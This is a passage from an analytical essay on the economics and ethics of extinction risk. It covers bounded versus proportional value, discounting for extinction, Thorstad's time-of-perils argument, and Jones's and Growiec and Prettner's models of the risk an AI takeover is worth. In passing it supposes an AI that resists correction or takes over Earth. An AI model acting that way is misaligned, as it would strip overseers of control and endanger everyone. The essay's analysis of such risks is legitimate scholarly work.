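where vᵢ(o) is the welfare of person i in outcome o, and f always rises but has an upper limit. (This V is the value of a whole outcome, unlike the V of a saved unit.)

A ceiling on how good the future can be fits many people's intuitions. Hardly anyone would exchange a future in which a hundred billion people live freely and very happily, on an unspoiled Earth and wherever else they choose, for a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. On the proportional view, people should accept that gamble if the better future is more than a thousand times as good, and a future in which people settle the galaxy easily would be.

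But if total value has a ceiling, the benefit of helping someone today depends on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt or live on distant planets, which is strange. And if the universe is already full of alien civilisations, everything humanity ever does might add only a tiny amount to the total. In that case, someone with the bounded view would make much the same choices as someone with the proportional view, because any smooth curve is almost straight over so short a stretch.

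Suffering is an even harder problem for the bounded view, because having ten times as many tortured beings seems about ten times as bad, however many there already are. Suppose goodness reaches its limit with one flourishing solar system, while badness has no limit. A future that filled the roughly 10^22 accessible star systems with suffering could then be 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gave such a future more than one chance in 10^22 would have to hope for human extinction. The bounded view can therefore lead to a more extreme conclusion than the proportional view, although it seemed more moderate.

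### Are nearly all futures either excellent or worthless?

If the value of the future has a low ceiling, almost any future in which people survive and flourish is close to the best possible. This is one of three arguments for the claim that, whatever anybody does, the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy. Dichotomy would justify Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

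Let P be the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. An action that changes them from P_b and K_b to P_x and K_x has a total effect of

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The first term comes from making the future safer and the second from making it better. In one of the paper's examples, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5% worse. If K_b is 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice, although it lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. This conflict between Maxipok and expected value could never happen under Dichotomy, because the second term would always be tiny.

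Another argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation would keep improving until it was nearly perfect. Very rich people run out of selfish uses for money, so even a weak wish to do good might eventually direct most of their spending. But other wishes may be just as hard to satisfy. Some people might want to be richer than everyone else, and others might build endless temples to their god. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments would change his mind could make sure he never heard them.

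The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may be so much better than other uses that only futures devoted to it are worth much. The paper sets the threshold for this at about a thousand times the average value of the other likely uses. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense, which suggests that extreme experiences could be far better than ordinary ones. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly. Neither finding is strong evidence about minds that engineers might one day design for happiness, so the paper is right to remain agnostic.

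Divided ownership is a better reason to reject Dichotomy, because it applies even if one use of resources is far better than the rest. If people who favour that use control 30% of the galaxies and the others waste theirs, the future will have about 30% of the value it could have had. Their share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and people alive today might influence it. The first division of space could also last, because star systems are so far apart that defenders may be able to hold them against much stronger attackers, and AI systems that copy themselves exactly could enforce the same constitution indefinitely.

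Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, though less decisively. Someone who is unsure whether futures fall into two clusters or are spread evenly should expect a fair number in between. A defender of Dichotomy can reply that the view deserves extra weight because the best futures would be much better if it is true. But the same reasoning would give still more weight to theories on which the best use of resources is a million or a trillion times better than the rest, and there is no obvious place to stop.

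### What a tenth of the resources is worth

The table compares an outcome where people with good aims end up with all accessible resources to one where they end up with 10% and the other 90% does neither good nor harm. The bounded example uses the formula 1 − exp(−x/0.01), where x is the share of resources that people use well, so using 1% of resources well produces 63% of the highest possible value.

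| How value depends on resources | Total value, compared with the best outcome | Value of one more unit, compared with the first unit |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10% | The same |
| Bounded, with a low ceiling | 99.995% | About 1/22,000 |
| In proportion, but one use is 1,000 times better than the rest and they miss it | 0.01% | The same |

On the bounded view, the outcome is therefore almost perfect and extra resources are almost worthless. If only one use of resources is really good, the total value may be close to zero even though everyone in charge of the 10% means well. If the other 90% creates suffering, the total value could be negative on any of these views.

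These differences greatly change the case for saving. The earlier invented example had a 20% chance of extinction, and savings grew twentyfold in every other outcome. V was 6.1 for a worker and 0.4 for a wealthy investor who wanted only to consume. If an investor instead wants to support as many good lives as possible, values them in proportion to their number, and can support each at the same cost later as now, w is 1 whenever people survive. V is then 0.8 × 20 = 16. On the bounded view in the table, V would be below 0.001 if a tenth of all resources were already devoted to good aims. Both figures compare saving with supporting more lives today. Spending to make humanity's survival more likely could be much better than either.

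The proportional view also makes ownership very important. If people divided the affectable universe in proportion to present wealth, someone with $1 million, or about two billionths of the total, would get about 40 galaxies. But there is no particular reason to expect such a division. Governments could forbid private claims in space, and *Beyond Existential Risk* itself suggests a temporary ban on acquiring resources there, to prevent them from being divided up too early. R could therefore easily be zero for an investor who expects to own galaxies.

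### Surviving without flourishing

In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter as much as making survival more likely. He defines Surviving as the probability of avoiding a nearly worthless future, and Flourishing as the value of the future if that happens. He expresses Flourishing as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future, which is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well.

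MacAskill illustrates the argument with 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which are close to his own views. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would then raise expected value by 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it by 0.8 × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Even raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

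This comparison depends almost entirely on the 10% estimate for Flourishing. If Flourishing were 95%, as a low ceiling on value might imply, eliminating the risk would add 19% and perfecting the surviving futures would add only 4%. MacAskill chooses a low figure because a society can be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of what is possible. Its inhabitants might never notice what they were missing, which also helps explain why so few people work on the problem.

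The 72% is also the value of a complete solution, which nobody knows how to achieve. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his argument, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in importance. Better laws on the rights of digital minds, for example, might improve the future permanently, but it is much easier to tell whether humanity is still alive in 2100 than whether its laws have put it on course for 12% of its potential rather than 10%.

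### Objections to counting possible people

All the enormous numbers come from adding up the welfare of people who may never exist. Many philosophers reject this approach, partly because of what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A world of ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each has a total of one trillion. A world of ten trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.2 each, has a total of two trillion. Adding up welfare therefore ranks the second world as better, which most people find hard to believe.

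Others hold a person-affecting view, on which people have duties mainly to those who exist or will exist anyway. If no one settles Andromeda, the people who would have lived there never exist, so they aren't harmed. Bostrom accepted that extinction would be a much smaller loss on this view. The people then alive would each lose perhaps 40 years of life, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. He added that almost everything people do changes who will be born, so hardly any future person could say that an earlier choice had made her worse off. On this view, resources kept for a million years would be worth next to nothing.

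There is an exception if people alive today could live long enough to use these resources. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, given how often technological forecasts fail. If extra years and greater mental powers don't lose their value as people gain more of them, a 1% chance of living for billions of years would be worth a great deal.

But it would also make speed much more important. About 0.75% of the people now alive die each year, and they would miss their chance if there were a year's delay. Someone who cared only about existing people would accept the delay only if it raised the chance of survival by about 0.75% in relative terms. Someone who counted everyone who could ever live, and used Ord's figure for the galaxies lost in a year, would accept it for an increase almost 40 million times smaller.

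## The view that extinction risk is a discount rate on the future

Someone who gives future people full moral weight can still discount the future, because those people may never exist. The economist Nicholas Stern did this in the Stern Review, his 2006 report on climate change for the British government. He rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds, but he added 0.1% a year to the usual discount for growing wealth to account for the chance that humanity dies out.

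At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, so the discount hardly affects the value of a pension. Over longer periods it becomes severe. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay defending concern for the distant future, calculates that this rate implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000, which is about how long people have farmed. Humanity's expected future would last only a thousand years, and the billions of years of starlight after that would count for almost nothing.

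Nobody has measured the 0.1% extinction risk. According to the essay, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks it is at least ten times too high. Many of the disasters people fear, such as nuclear war, would probably leave survivors who badly need resources, so a saver shouldn't count them as extinction.

### Thorstad's argument

It seems obvious that the more likely extinction is, the more important it must be to prevent it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this is often false. His simplest model assumes that every century of human life has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing has any value afterwards. The expected value of the future is then

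v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk of extinction is 20% a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1% a century.

Now suppose that somebody can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

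fr × v/r = fv.

The risk cancels out because, when r is higher, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by more, but the future humanity can then expect is correspondingly shorter. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

Halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 2% risk, so it may be fairer to compare cuts of one percentage point. Such a cut is worth 0.01 × v/r, so it is less valuable when the risk is higher. It is worth a twentieth of a century's value when the risk is 20% and half a century's value when it is 2%.

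Thorstad tries several ways to defend the pessimist's position. If each century is better than the last, preventing extinction is worth more, but mainly to people who think extinction is unlikely. Suppose value grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space at a constant speed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 60 times the present century if the risk is 20%, and about 75 million times if it is 0.2%. Alternatively, people today might be able to lower the risk in every future century. If the risk is 20%, permanently cutting it by a tenth is still worth only five-ninths of a century.

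Thorstad concludes that many people who are pessimistic about extinction have overestimated the importance of preventing it. An action that lowers this century's risk by one part in a trillion is worth about a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. This also challenges longtermism, the view that the best thing people can do now is to benefit the far future. Opponents of longtermism often rely on pure time preference, which many philosophers find hard to justify. If Thorstad is right, a high and lasting extinction risk would justify discounting the far future without pure time preference.

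### If the danger is temporary

The result changes completely if the risk falls after this century. Let r_safe be the risk in each later century. Surviving this one is now worth v/r_safe instead of v/r, so the cut is worth

fr × v/r_safe = fv × r/r_safe.

With r at 20% and r_safe at 0.1%, lowering this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries instead of 0.1, or 200 times as much as before. A higher estimate of current risk also makes prevention more valuable here, because r no longer cancels.

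Thorstad accepts this. He uses the term "time of perils hypothesis" for the belief that risk is high now but will soon be very low, and points out that the dangerous period has to be short as well as temporary. The table gives his figures for a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming a 20% risk in each dangerous century.

| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
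|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving it, so it hardly matters how good life would be afterward. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be out of danger after a weekend and should do almost anything to survive it. The other has to get through a year and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

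Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short, because people who think extinction is likely mostly blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. He doesn't examine whether AI might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. He considers that question too large for one paper, but it is the most important one for anyone who expects superintelligence.

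### A one-off danger is not a yearly rate

Asteroids and nuclear war threaten humanity for as long as the conditions that make them possible last. Philosophers call these state risks, and a yearly rate describes them reasonably well. Transition risks arise during a change from one condition to another. The arrival of superintelligence could be a transition risk, because a superintelligence that is going to kill everyone might do so early.

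Suppose the transition takes ten years and carries a 20% risk of extinction, or about 2.2% a year, and that the risk afterwards is 0.01% a year. Humanity then has about a 72% chance of still existing after a thousand years. Someone who treated the 2.2% as permanent would put that chance at about 2 in 10 billion.

The transition lowers the value of everything a saver keeps until afterwards by the same 20%. A foundation choosing between spending in 2100 and spending in 2200 can ignore this risk if the transition is over by 2100, because both plans fail in the same cases. It only has to consider the later hazard, which reduces the value by another 1% over the extra century.

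The danger may also not exist. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Talbot Page, who wrote about environmental risks, on hazards that have "only one 'trial'". Superintelligence is either possible or not, and humanity doesn't face that risk anew each year. So a 20% risk could mean a certain transition that is moderately dangerous, or a 40% chance of a very dangerous one. In both cases, anyone still alive afterwards would no longer face the risk.

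However, surviving the arrival of superintelligence might not end the danger. People could build further systems with bad goals, and an AI that behaved well at first could later cause harm and resist correction. The essay acknowledges that some of the risk could remain unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. The 0.01% in the example is therefore as important an assumption as the 20%.

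### Uncertainty about the hazard

A constant rate is also misleading when nobody knows what the rate is. Suppose the extinction hazard is either 1% or 0.01% a year, with equal odds. The chance of surviving for t years is the average of the two survival probabilities:

S(t) = ½exp(−0.01t) + ½exp(−0.0001t).

The effective rate over t years is the constant hazard that would give the same S(t), which is −ln S(t)/t.

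| Years from now | Chance of survival | Effective yearly rate | Chance of survival at the average hazard, 0.505% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 0.39% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 0.02% | about 1 in 10^22 |

The effective rate falls over time because long survival is evidence that the hazard is low. People still alive after a century should lower the probability of the 1% hazard from 50% to 27%, and after a thousand years they could practically rule it out. From then on, the chance of survival stays at half what it would be if the hazard were known to be low.

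In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about interest rates should lead people to discount the far future at the lowest rate they think possible. Official practice has also moved toward lower rates for the distant future. The British Treasury's discount rate, whose formula includes a term for catastrophes, starts at 3.5% and declines after thirty years, according to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020).

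Weitzman's argument was controversial when applied to interest rates. He averaged the present values of a future benefit, which makes the effective rate fall, but the economist Christian Gollier showed that averaging the future values of a present cost makes it rise. Extinction doesn't raise this puzzle, because the chance that humanity survives is the average of its chances under each hazard, weighted by how likely each hazard is.

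Even modest doubts about Stern's figure therefore make a large difference. If his 0.1% and the rate Ng suggests, which is ten times lower, are equally likely, the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises from less than 1 in 22,000 to about 18%.

Uncertainty about r makes the future much more valuable, but it doesn't refute Thorstad. In his simple model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv whatever r is, so it is still worth fv when r is uncertain. To avoid his conclusion, a critic has to assign some probability to risk being much lower later than it is now.

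Suppose there is a 10% chance that extinction risk falls from 20% this century to 0.01% in each later century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 200 centuries in the first case and a tenth of a century in the second. The expected value is about 20 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a probability of 5–10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement. Even with a probability of 0.5%, the cut would be worth about 1.1 centuries, eleven times as much as in Thorstad's simple model.

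### The Paradox of Doom

Thorstad examines how valuable prevention is, while Growiec and Prettner examine in *The Paradox of Doom* how much people will want it. They too find that more danger can mean less prevention. In their model of the family, births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so people who come to think extinction is more likely become more impatient, even if they care about their descendants as much as themselves. Impatient people invest less in anything that takes a long time to pay off, which can include preventing extinction.

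Growiec and Prettner find that someone who cares about her descendants reacts more strongly to a higher extinction hazard than to an equal rise in her own risk of death. They also consider people who value the future only for the survival of their genes. Each child carries about half of a parent's genes and so only partly replaces the parent. The risk of their own death therefore makes these people somewhat impatient too.

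The impatience comes from not knowing when extinction will happen. If everyone knew that humanity would die out in 2100, extinction would give them no reason to prefer spending in 2040 to spending in 2050, though they would have no use for savings after 2100.

A simple calculation shows when the paradox holds. With constant welfare u per year, removing a constant hazard h entirely raises the value of the future from u/(ρ + h) to u/ρ, a gain of

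u/ρ − u/(ρ + h) = uh/(ρ(ρ + h)).

This gain rises with h, but the gain from a very small permanent cut, which is u/(ρ + h)² per unit of hazard removed, falls as h rises. The table shows both gains for ρ = 1%, along with the gain from a cut proportional to the hazard, all measured in years' worth of present welfare.

| Extinction hazard per year | Remove it entirely | Cut it by 0.01 percentage points | Cut it by one hundredth of itself |
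|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 83 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

So the paradox holds for small cuts of a fixed size, but not for eliminating the hazard entirely. For proportional cuts, the gain rises until the hazard equals the rate of impatience and then falls. Someone who thinks the hazard is 5% a year should care little about a programme that removes a five-hundredth of it, but should pay more for one that removes all of it than someone with a lower estimate should.

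Growiec and Prettner allow that impatient people might still support a measure if they believed it would lower the risk, because they could then lower their estimate of the hazard. They treat this as the only exception, but it is a large one, since people rarely pay for prevention they expect to fail.

The paradox is stronger when prevention takes time. If the hazard is 2% a year and a defence takes thirty years to build, humanity has only a 55% chance of surviving until it is ready. A ban that takes effect next year loses only 2% of its value to this risk. So rising danger makes people less willing to pay for slow prevention but has little effect on what they will pay for fast prevention.

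Growiec and Prettner offer the paradox as one explanation for why governments spend so little on preventing extinction. But they write that governments behave as if the hazard were about zero, and anyone who ignores the risk can't have become impatient because of it. The paradox is better understood as a warning that persuading people of the danger may not be enough to make them act.

### Will richer societies pay for safety?

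Whether the hazard will fall is partly an economic question. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society that grows richer and can give up some of its consumption to be safer. The most it could consume is A, which rises with technology, and it actually consumes a share x of this. The rest goes on safety, which could mean banning a dangerous but profitable process or paying for the early detection of pandemics. The hazard is

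h = h₀ × A^α × x^β,

with β greater than both α and 1. If x stays the same, new technology makes the world more dangerous. But because β is greater than α, a society that kept its consumption constant and used all its growth for safety could make the hazard fall.

A planner decides how much consumption to give up to reduce the extinction hazard. When people are poor, extra consumption does them a lot of good and the future they could lose isn't yet worth much, so the planner lets them consume everything and the hazard grows with technology. Once they are rich, extra consumption adds little to their welfare and they have much more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard therefore rises, peaks and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar one for pollution as countries grow richer.

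Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard falls fast enough that the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total. In the model, this depends on the curvature of utility, θ. When θ is above 1, the value of civilisation approaches a ceiling, and the planner eventually lowers the hazard by a constant percentage every year, which makes the total finite. When θ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years from the start. If impatience and growth are both 2% a year and β exceeds α by 1, the hazard approaches 1/t, and if humanity reaches year 10,000, it has only about a 50% chance of reaching year 20,000. When θ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. The total is infinite when θ is 1 or below, so extinction is eventually certain.

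In one simulation, with θ = 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, the hazard starts from Stern's 0.1% today, rises for about 25 years and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. With a constant hazard of 0.1%, that chance would be zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly so that the peak would come soon and the curve would be easy to see, so the 65% isn't a forecast.

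Faster technological progress makes survival more likely in this model because society spends less time in the dangerous stage. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If progress stopped permanently, society would face a constant risk of extinction, which would make extinction certain eventually.

This is much less clear when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If every new invention carries its own fixed risk, introducing them all ten years sooner does not change the total risk. Under other assumptions, speed can raise or lower it. Superintelligence could be dangerous to develop, so the ten-year leap is a poor guide to how fast anyone should build it. The abstract of a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) makes a more confident claim about technology in general, that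 the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model, in which consumption caused the danger. He objected that rogue AI and engineered diseases come from technology, and that a society can't necessarily escape them by consuming less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model survives this criticism, and in it technology does raise the hazard directly. But the model still assumes that spending on safety always works. Thorstad's counterexample is a system for deflecting asteroids. It could save humanity from an impact, but miners or armies could also use it to send an asteroid towards the Earth, and some of the people most worried about extinction think that developing it would increase the danger.

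The other weakness is the assumption of a planner. Safety from extinction benefits everyone, so each country would prefer the others to pay for it. A country with 5% of the world's people receives roughly 5% of the benefit, so if it considers only its own citizens, it will refuse to spend $1 billion on a measure worth less than $20 billion to the world. Short election cycles make this worse, because most of the people who would benefit haven't been born. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a bad enough policy failure could overturn their result, and Growiec and Prettner say a lack of coordination could stop the hazard from falling.

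Rivalry between countries could be more dangerous than stinginess. A critic of the original model argues in the discussion thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however much they already consume. A rich country may need extra consumption less, but it also has more to lose in a war. If the same is true of AI, rival governments wouldn't slow down just because they were rich.

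### Wisdom, space and stable institutions

Some pessimists hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad doubts that this would reduce the risk enough. If the countries of the world united, they would take account of everybody who might die instead of only their own citizens. The largest countries each have more than 5% of the world's population, so prevention would become at most twenty times as important to them. But the risk would have to fall 200-fold to go from 20% a century to 0.1%. He also doubts that voters would support a government much more patient than they are.

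Settling other planets would protect people well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to destroy two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates the natural risk of existential catastrophe at only one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six from all causes. Colonists on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, and a group able to kill everyone on Earth with an engineered disease could probably get it to Mars. Settling other star systems would give better protection because they are so far apart, but Thorstad expects that to take many millennia. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving one millennium.

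The low natural risk also supports Thorstad's critics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that humanity's chance of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. If humanity eliminated the risks it creates, the total risk could fall to the level in the bottom row of Thorstad's table. The future would then be extremely valuable even if no one settled another planet.

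Superintelligence might end the risk of extinction. AI systems that several governments had jointly built and inspected could enforce a treaty against the most dangerous weapons, and unlike human officials they wouldn't retire or lose interest. They could look for secret laboratories everywhere at once. If well-behaved AIs already controlled most of the world's computers and factories, a new one with bad goals would start out far outnumbered. Nobody has shown that such a system would work for even a century, and it would have to work ten thousand times as long for humanity to survive a million years. But even a 10% chance of lasting safety would keep the effective discount rate for extinction close to zero over very long periods.

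These institutions would need enough power to stop anyone, anywhere, from building a dangerous machine, and they could use that power to cancel old property claims. Humanity might then have an excellent chance of surviving for a million years while a fortune saved today had almost no chance of still belonging to its owner's heirs.

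## How the worth of extra consumption weighs growth against survival

Protecting humanity from extinction may mean accepting slower growth or never building superintelligence. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much people would gain from becoming enormously richer. A rich enough future can justify a large risk of extinction if extra consumption keeps adding value, but even unlimited wealth can justify only a small risk if that value levels off. The curvature of utility, θ, therefore affects how much risk a society should accept to get rich, as well as how much a saved dollar is worth to someone who is already rich.

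### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a benevolent planner has two options. Without superintelligence, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and nobody faces any risk of extinction. With it, everyone dies immediately with probability p, and otherwise consumption grows by 25% a year. Let W₀ be total discounted welfare without superintelligence, and W_A total discounted welfare with it if people survive. If extinction counts as zero, the gamble is worth (1 − p)W_A. The planner is indifferent when this equals W₀, so the break-even risk is

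p* = 1 − W₀/W_A.

The following numbers are illustrative. Pure time preference, ρ, is 2% a year, and people initially consume 20 times what they need for subsistence.

With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), welfare at time t is ln 20 + gt, where g is the growth rate. Adding this up over all future years, with discounting, gives

W = ln 20/ρ + g/ρ².

- W₀ = 2.996/0.02 + 0.0175/0.0004 = 149.8 + 43.75 = 193.5
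- W_A = 2.996/0.02 + 0.25/0.0004 = 149.8 + 625 = 774.8
- p* = 1 − 193.5/774.8 = 75%

For θ above 1, it helps to write the utility function as

u(C) = (1 − 1/C^(θ−1))/(θ − 1).

As people grow richer, 1/C^(θ−1) shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, which is why utility has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1). At θ = 2 utility is simply 1 − 1/C, and people at 20 times subsistence have already reached 0.95. Total welfare is

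W = 1/ρ − 1/(20(ρ + g)).

- W₀ = 50 − 1/(20 × 0.0375) = 48.67
- W_A = 50 − 1/(20 × 0.27) = 49.81
- p* = 1 − 48.67/49.81 = 2.3%

Even infinite consumption from the first day would raise the second answer only to 2.7%. Ordinary growth would make people almost six times richer within a century and bring their utility to 0.99, so superintelligence would mostly deliver those gains sooner.

With logarithmic utility, the break-even risk would fall only from 75% to about 61% if the 25% growth stopped after forty years, when people were 22,000 times as rich as now, instead of continuing forever.

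### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones bases his version of the calculation on what people already pay to avoid dying. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. All the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors keep the higher consumption forever.

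Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and δ is the yearly risk, society should stop when

v = g/δ = 10%/1% = 10.

So it should carry on until v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, rises from six to ten. With logarithmic utility, v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. At θ = 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%.

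The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop once v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, society should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones made up both risk figures, and he doesn't claim to know which is closer to the truth.

His second model avoids the problem by calculating the largest one-off extinction risk worth taking. Readers in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* compared this to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter". In the model, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate may also halve.

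| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Longer lives change the answer because the ceiling on utility applies only within each year. More consumption adds little to a year that is already very good, but an extra year of good life adds a lot. At θ = 2, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26% even without faster growth.

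However, the result depends on what happens to births. Jones's planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each year and keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean a larger population. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, and the population stayed the same, the planner would gain nothing from longer lives, because an old person's year would replace a young person's. The figures also fit a planner who cares only about people alive today and has a pure time preference of 1%. That planner would value longer lives for the sake of the people who live them.

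The difference becomes more extreme when Jones lowers the discount rate to give the future more weight, assuming infinite consumption at θ = 2. If death rates don't change, the cut-off falls from 7% to 3%, because society would be risking a longer future for a benefit that ordinary growth would eventually provide. If death rates halve, the cut-off rises to 91%, because the population then grows faster for ever and the planner cares about nearly all of it.

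### Why the discount rate sometimes doesn't matter

In Jones's simplest model, the answer does not depend on ρ. In *Robust longterm comparisons*, Ord finds this surprising, because economists and philosophers who disagree about the far future usually disagree about ρ. He shows that the same result holds in a much wider range of cases.

Let D(t) be the weight that someone gives to welfare at time t, n(t) the number of people alive and u(t) the welfare of each. The value of the whole future, again written V, is

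V = ∫ D(t)n(t)u(t) dt.

Suppose a new technology multiplies everyone's welfare by k at every date, but people survive its development only with probability s. If the future is worth V without the technology, it is worth s × kV with it, which is better if s is above 1/k. The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 1/k, whatever D and n are. A later extinction hazard doesn't change this if it is the same with and without the technology.

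By this rule, making life twice as good would justify a 50% risk of extinction, and making it ten times as good would justify a 90% risk. Ord finds the second figure a little disconcerting. But θ determines whether such improvements are possible. With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), people who consume 20 times subsistence would have to consume 400 times subsistence to double their welfare, and about ten trillion times subsistence to multiply it by ten. At θ = 2, their welfare can rise by only about 5%, so no amount of wealth would justify a risk above 5%.

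The discount rate matters again if the benefit grows over time. In the break-even calculation, reducing ρ from 2% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 75% to 91% with logarithmic utility but lowers it from 2.3% to 0.5% at θ = 2. A more patient planner accepts more risk under logarithmic utility because growth keeps adding welfare, but less at θ = 2 because growth only brings utility near its upper bound sooner.

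Superintelligence could also justify some risk by protecting people from other dangers. Suppose it cut the later extinction hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% a year and did nothing else. With constant welfare, the value of the future is again proportional to 1/(ρ + h). At ρ = 2%, the protection would justify a one-off extinction risk of only about 4%. At 0.2% it would justify 30%, and with no time preference, 90%. For a patient planner, this may be a stronger reason to build superintelligence than any increase in consumption, because protection doesn't lose value as people grow richer. However, Growiec and Prettner think the risk from misaligned AI is several orders of magnitude greater than the risks it could remove, and they point out that AI might also make some of those risks worse.

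Finally, the discount rate matters when society can wait. Ord compares the gamble to a man dying of thirst, who might reasonably pay a million dollars for a bottle of water but shouldn't if a shop nearby sells it for a dollar. Most people who worry about AI want to develop it more carefully rather than forgo it forever. Suppose AI would make life ten times as good but currently carries a 20% risk of extinction, and waiting ten years would make it safer. If ρ is 0.2%, the wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk to 18.6% or less. If ρ is 2%, the risk has to fall to 4.5%, and if ρ is 5%, waiting isn't worthwhile even if it eliminates the risk.

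These calculations are easy to get wrong. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post that extends Jones's model, included a table of optimal pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, a coding error had led to the wrong optimum, and a pause was best after all for some parameter values.

### How much risk Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts

Growiec and Prettner calculate the acceptable risk across their whole range of θ and ρ, with growth of 5% to 40% a year after an AI takeover. The table gives their results for ρ = 3% and growth of 30%. In the last column, the yearly hazard rises with consumption up to a limit.

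| θ | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Largest acceptable limit on the yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty | 20 years | 8.9% |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 0.009% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 0.00004% |

At θ = 0.7, welfare grows faster than the planner discounts it, so the value of a surviving future is infinite and any chance of reaching it is worth taking. This is hard to take as a serious recommendation. At θ = 1, the acceptable immediate risk ranges from 5.5% to 91%, depending on growth and patience. The paper's preferred value is θ = 1.5, at which the acceptable risk never exceeds about 0.3%.

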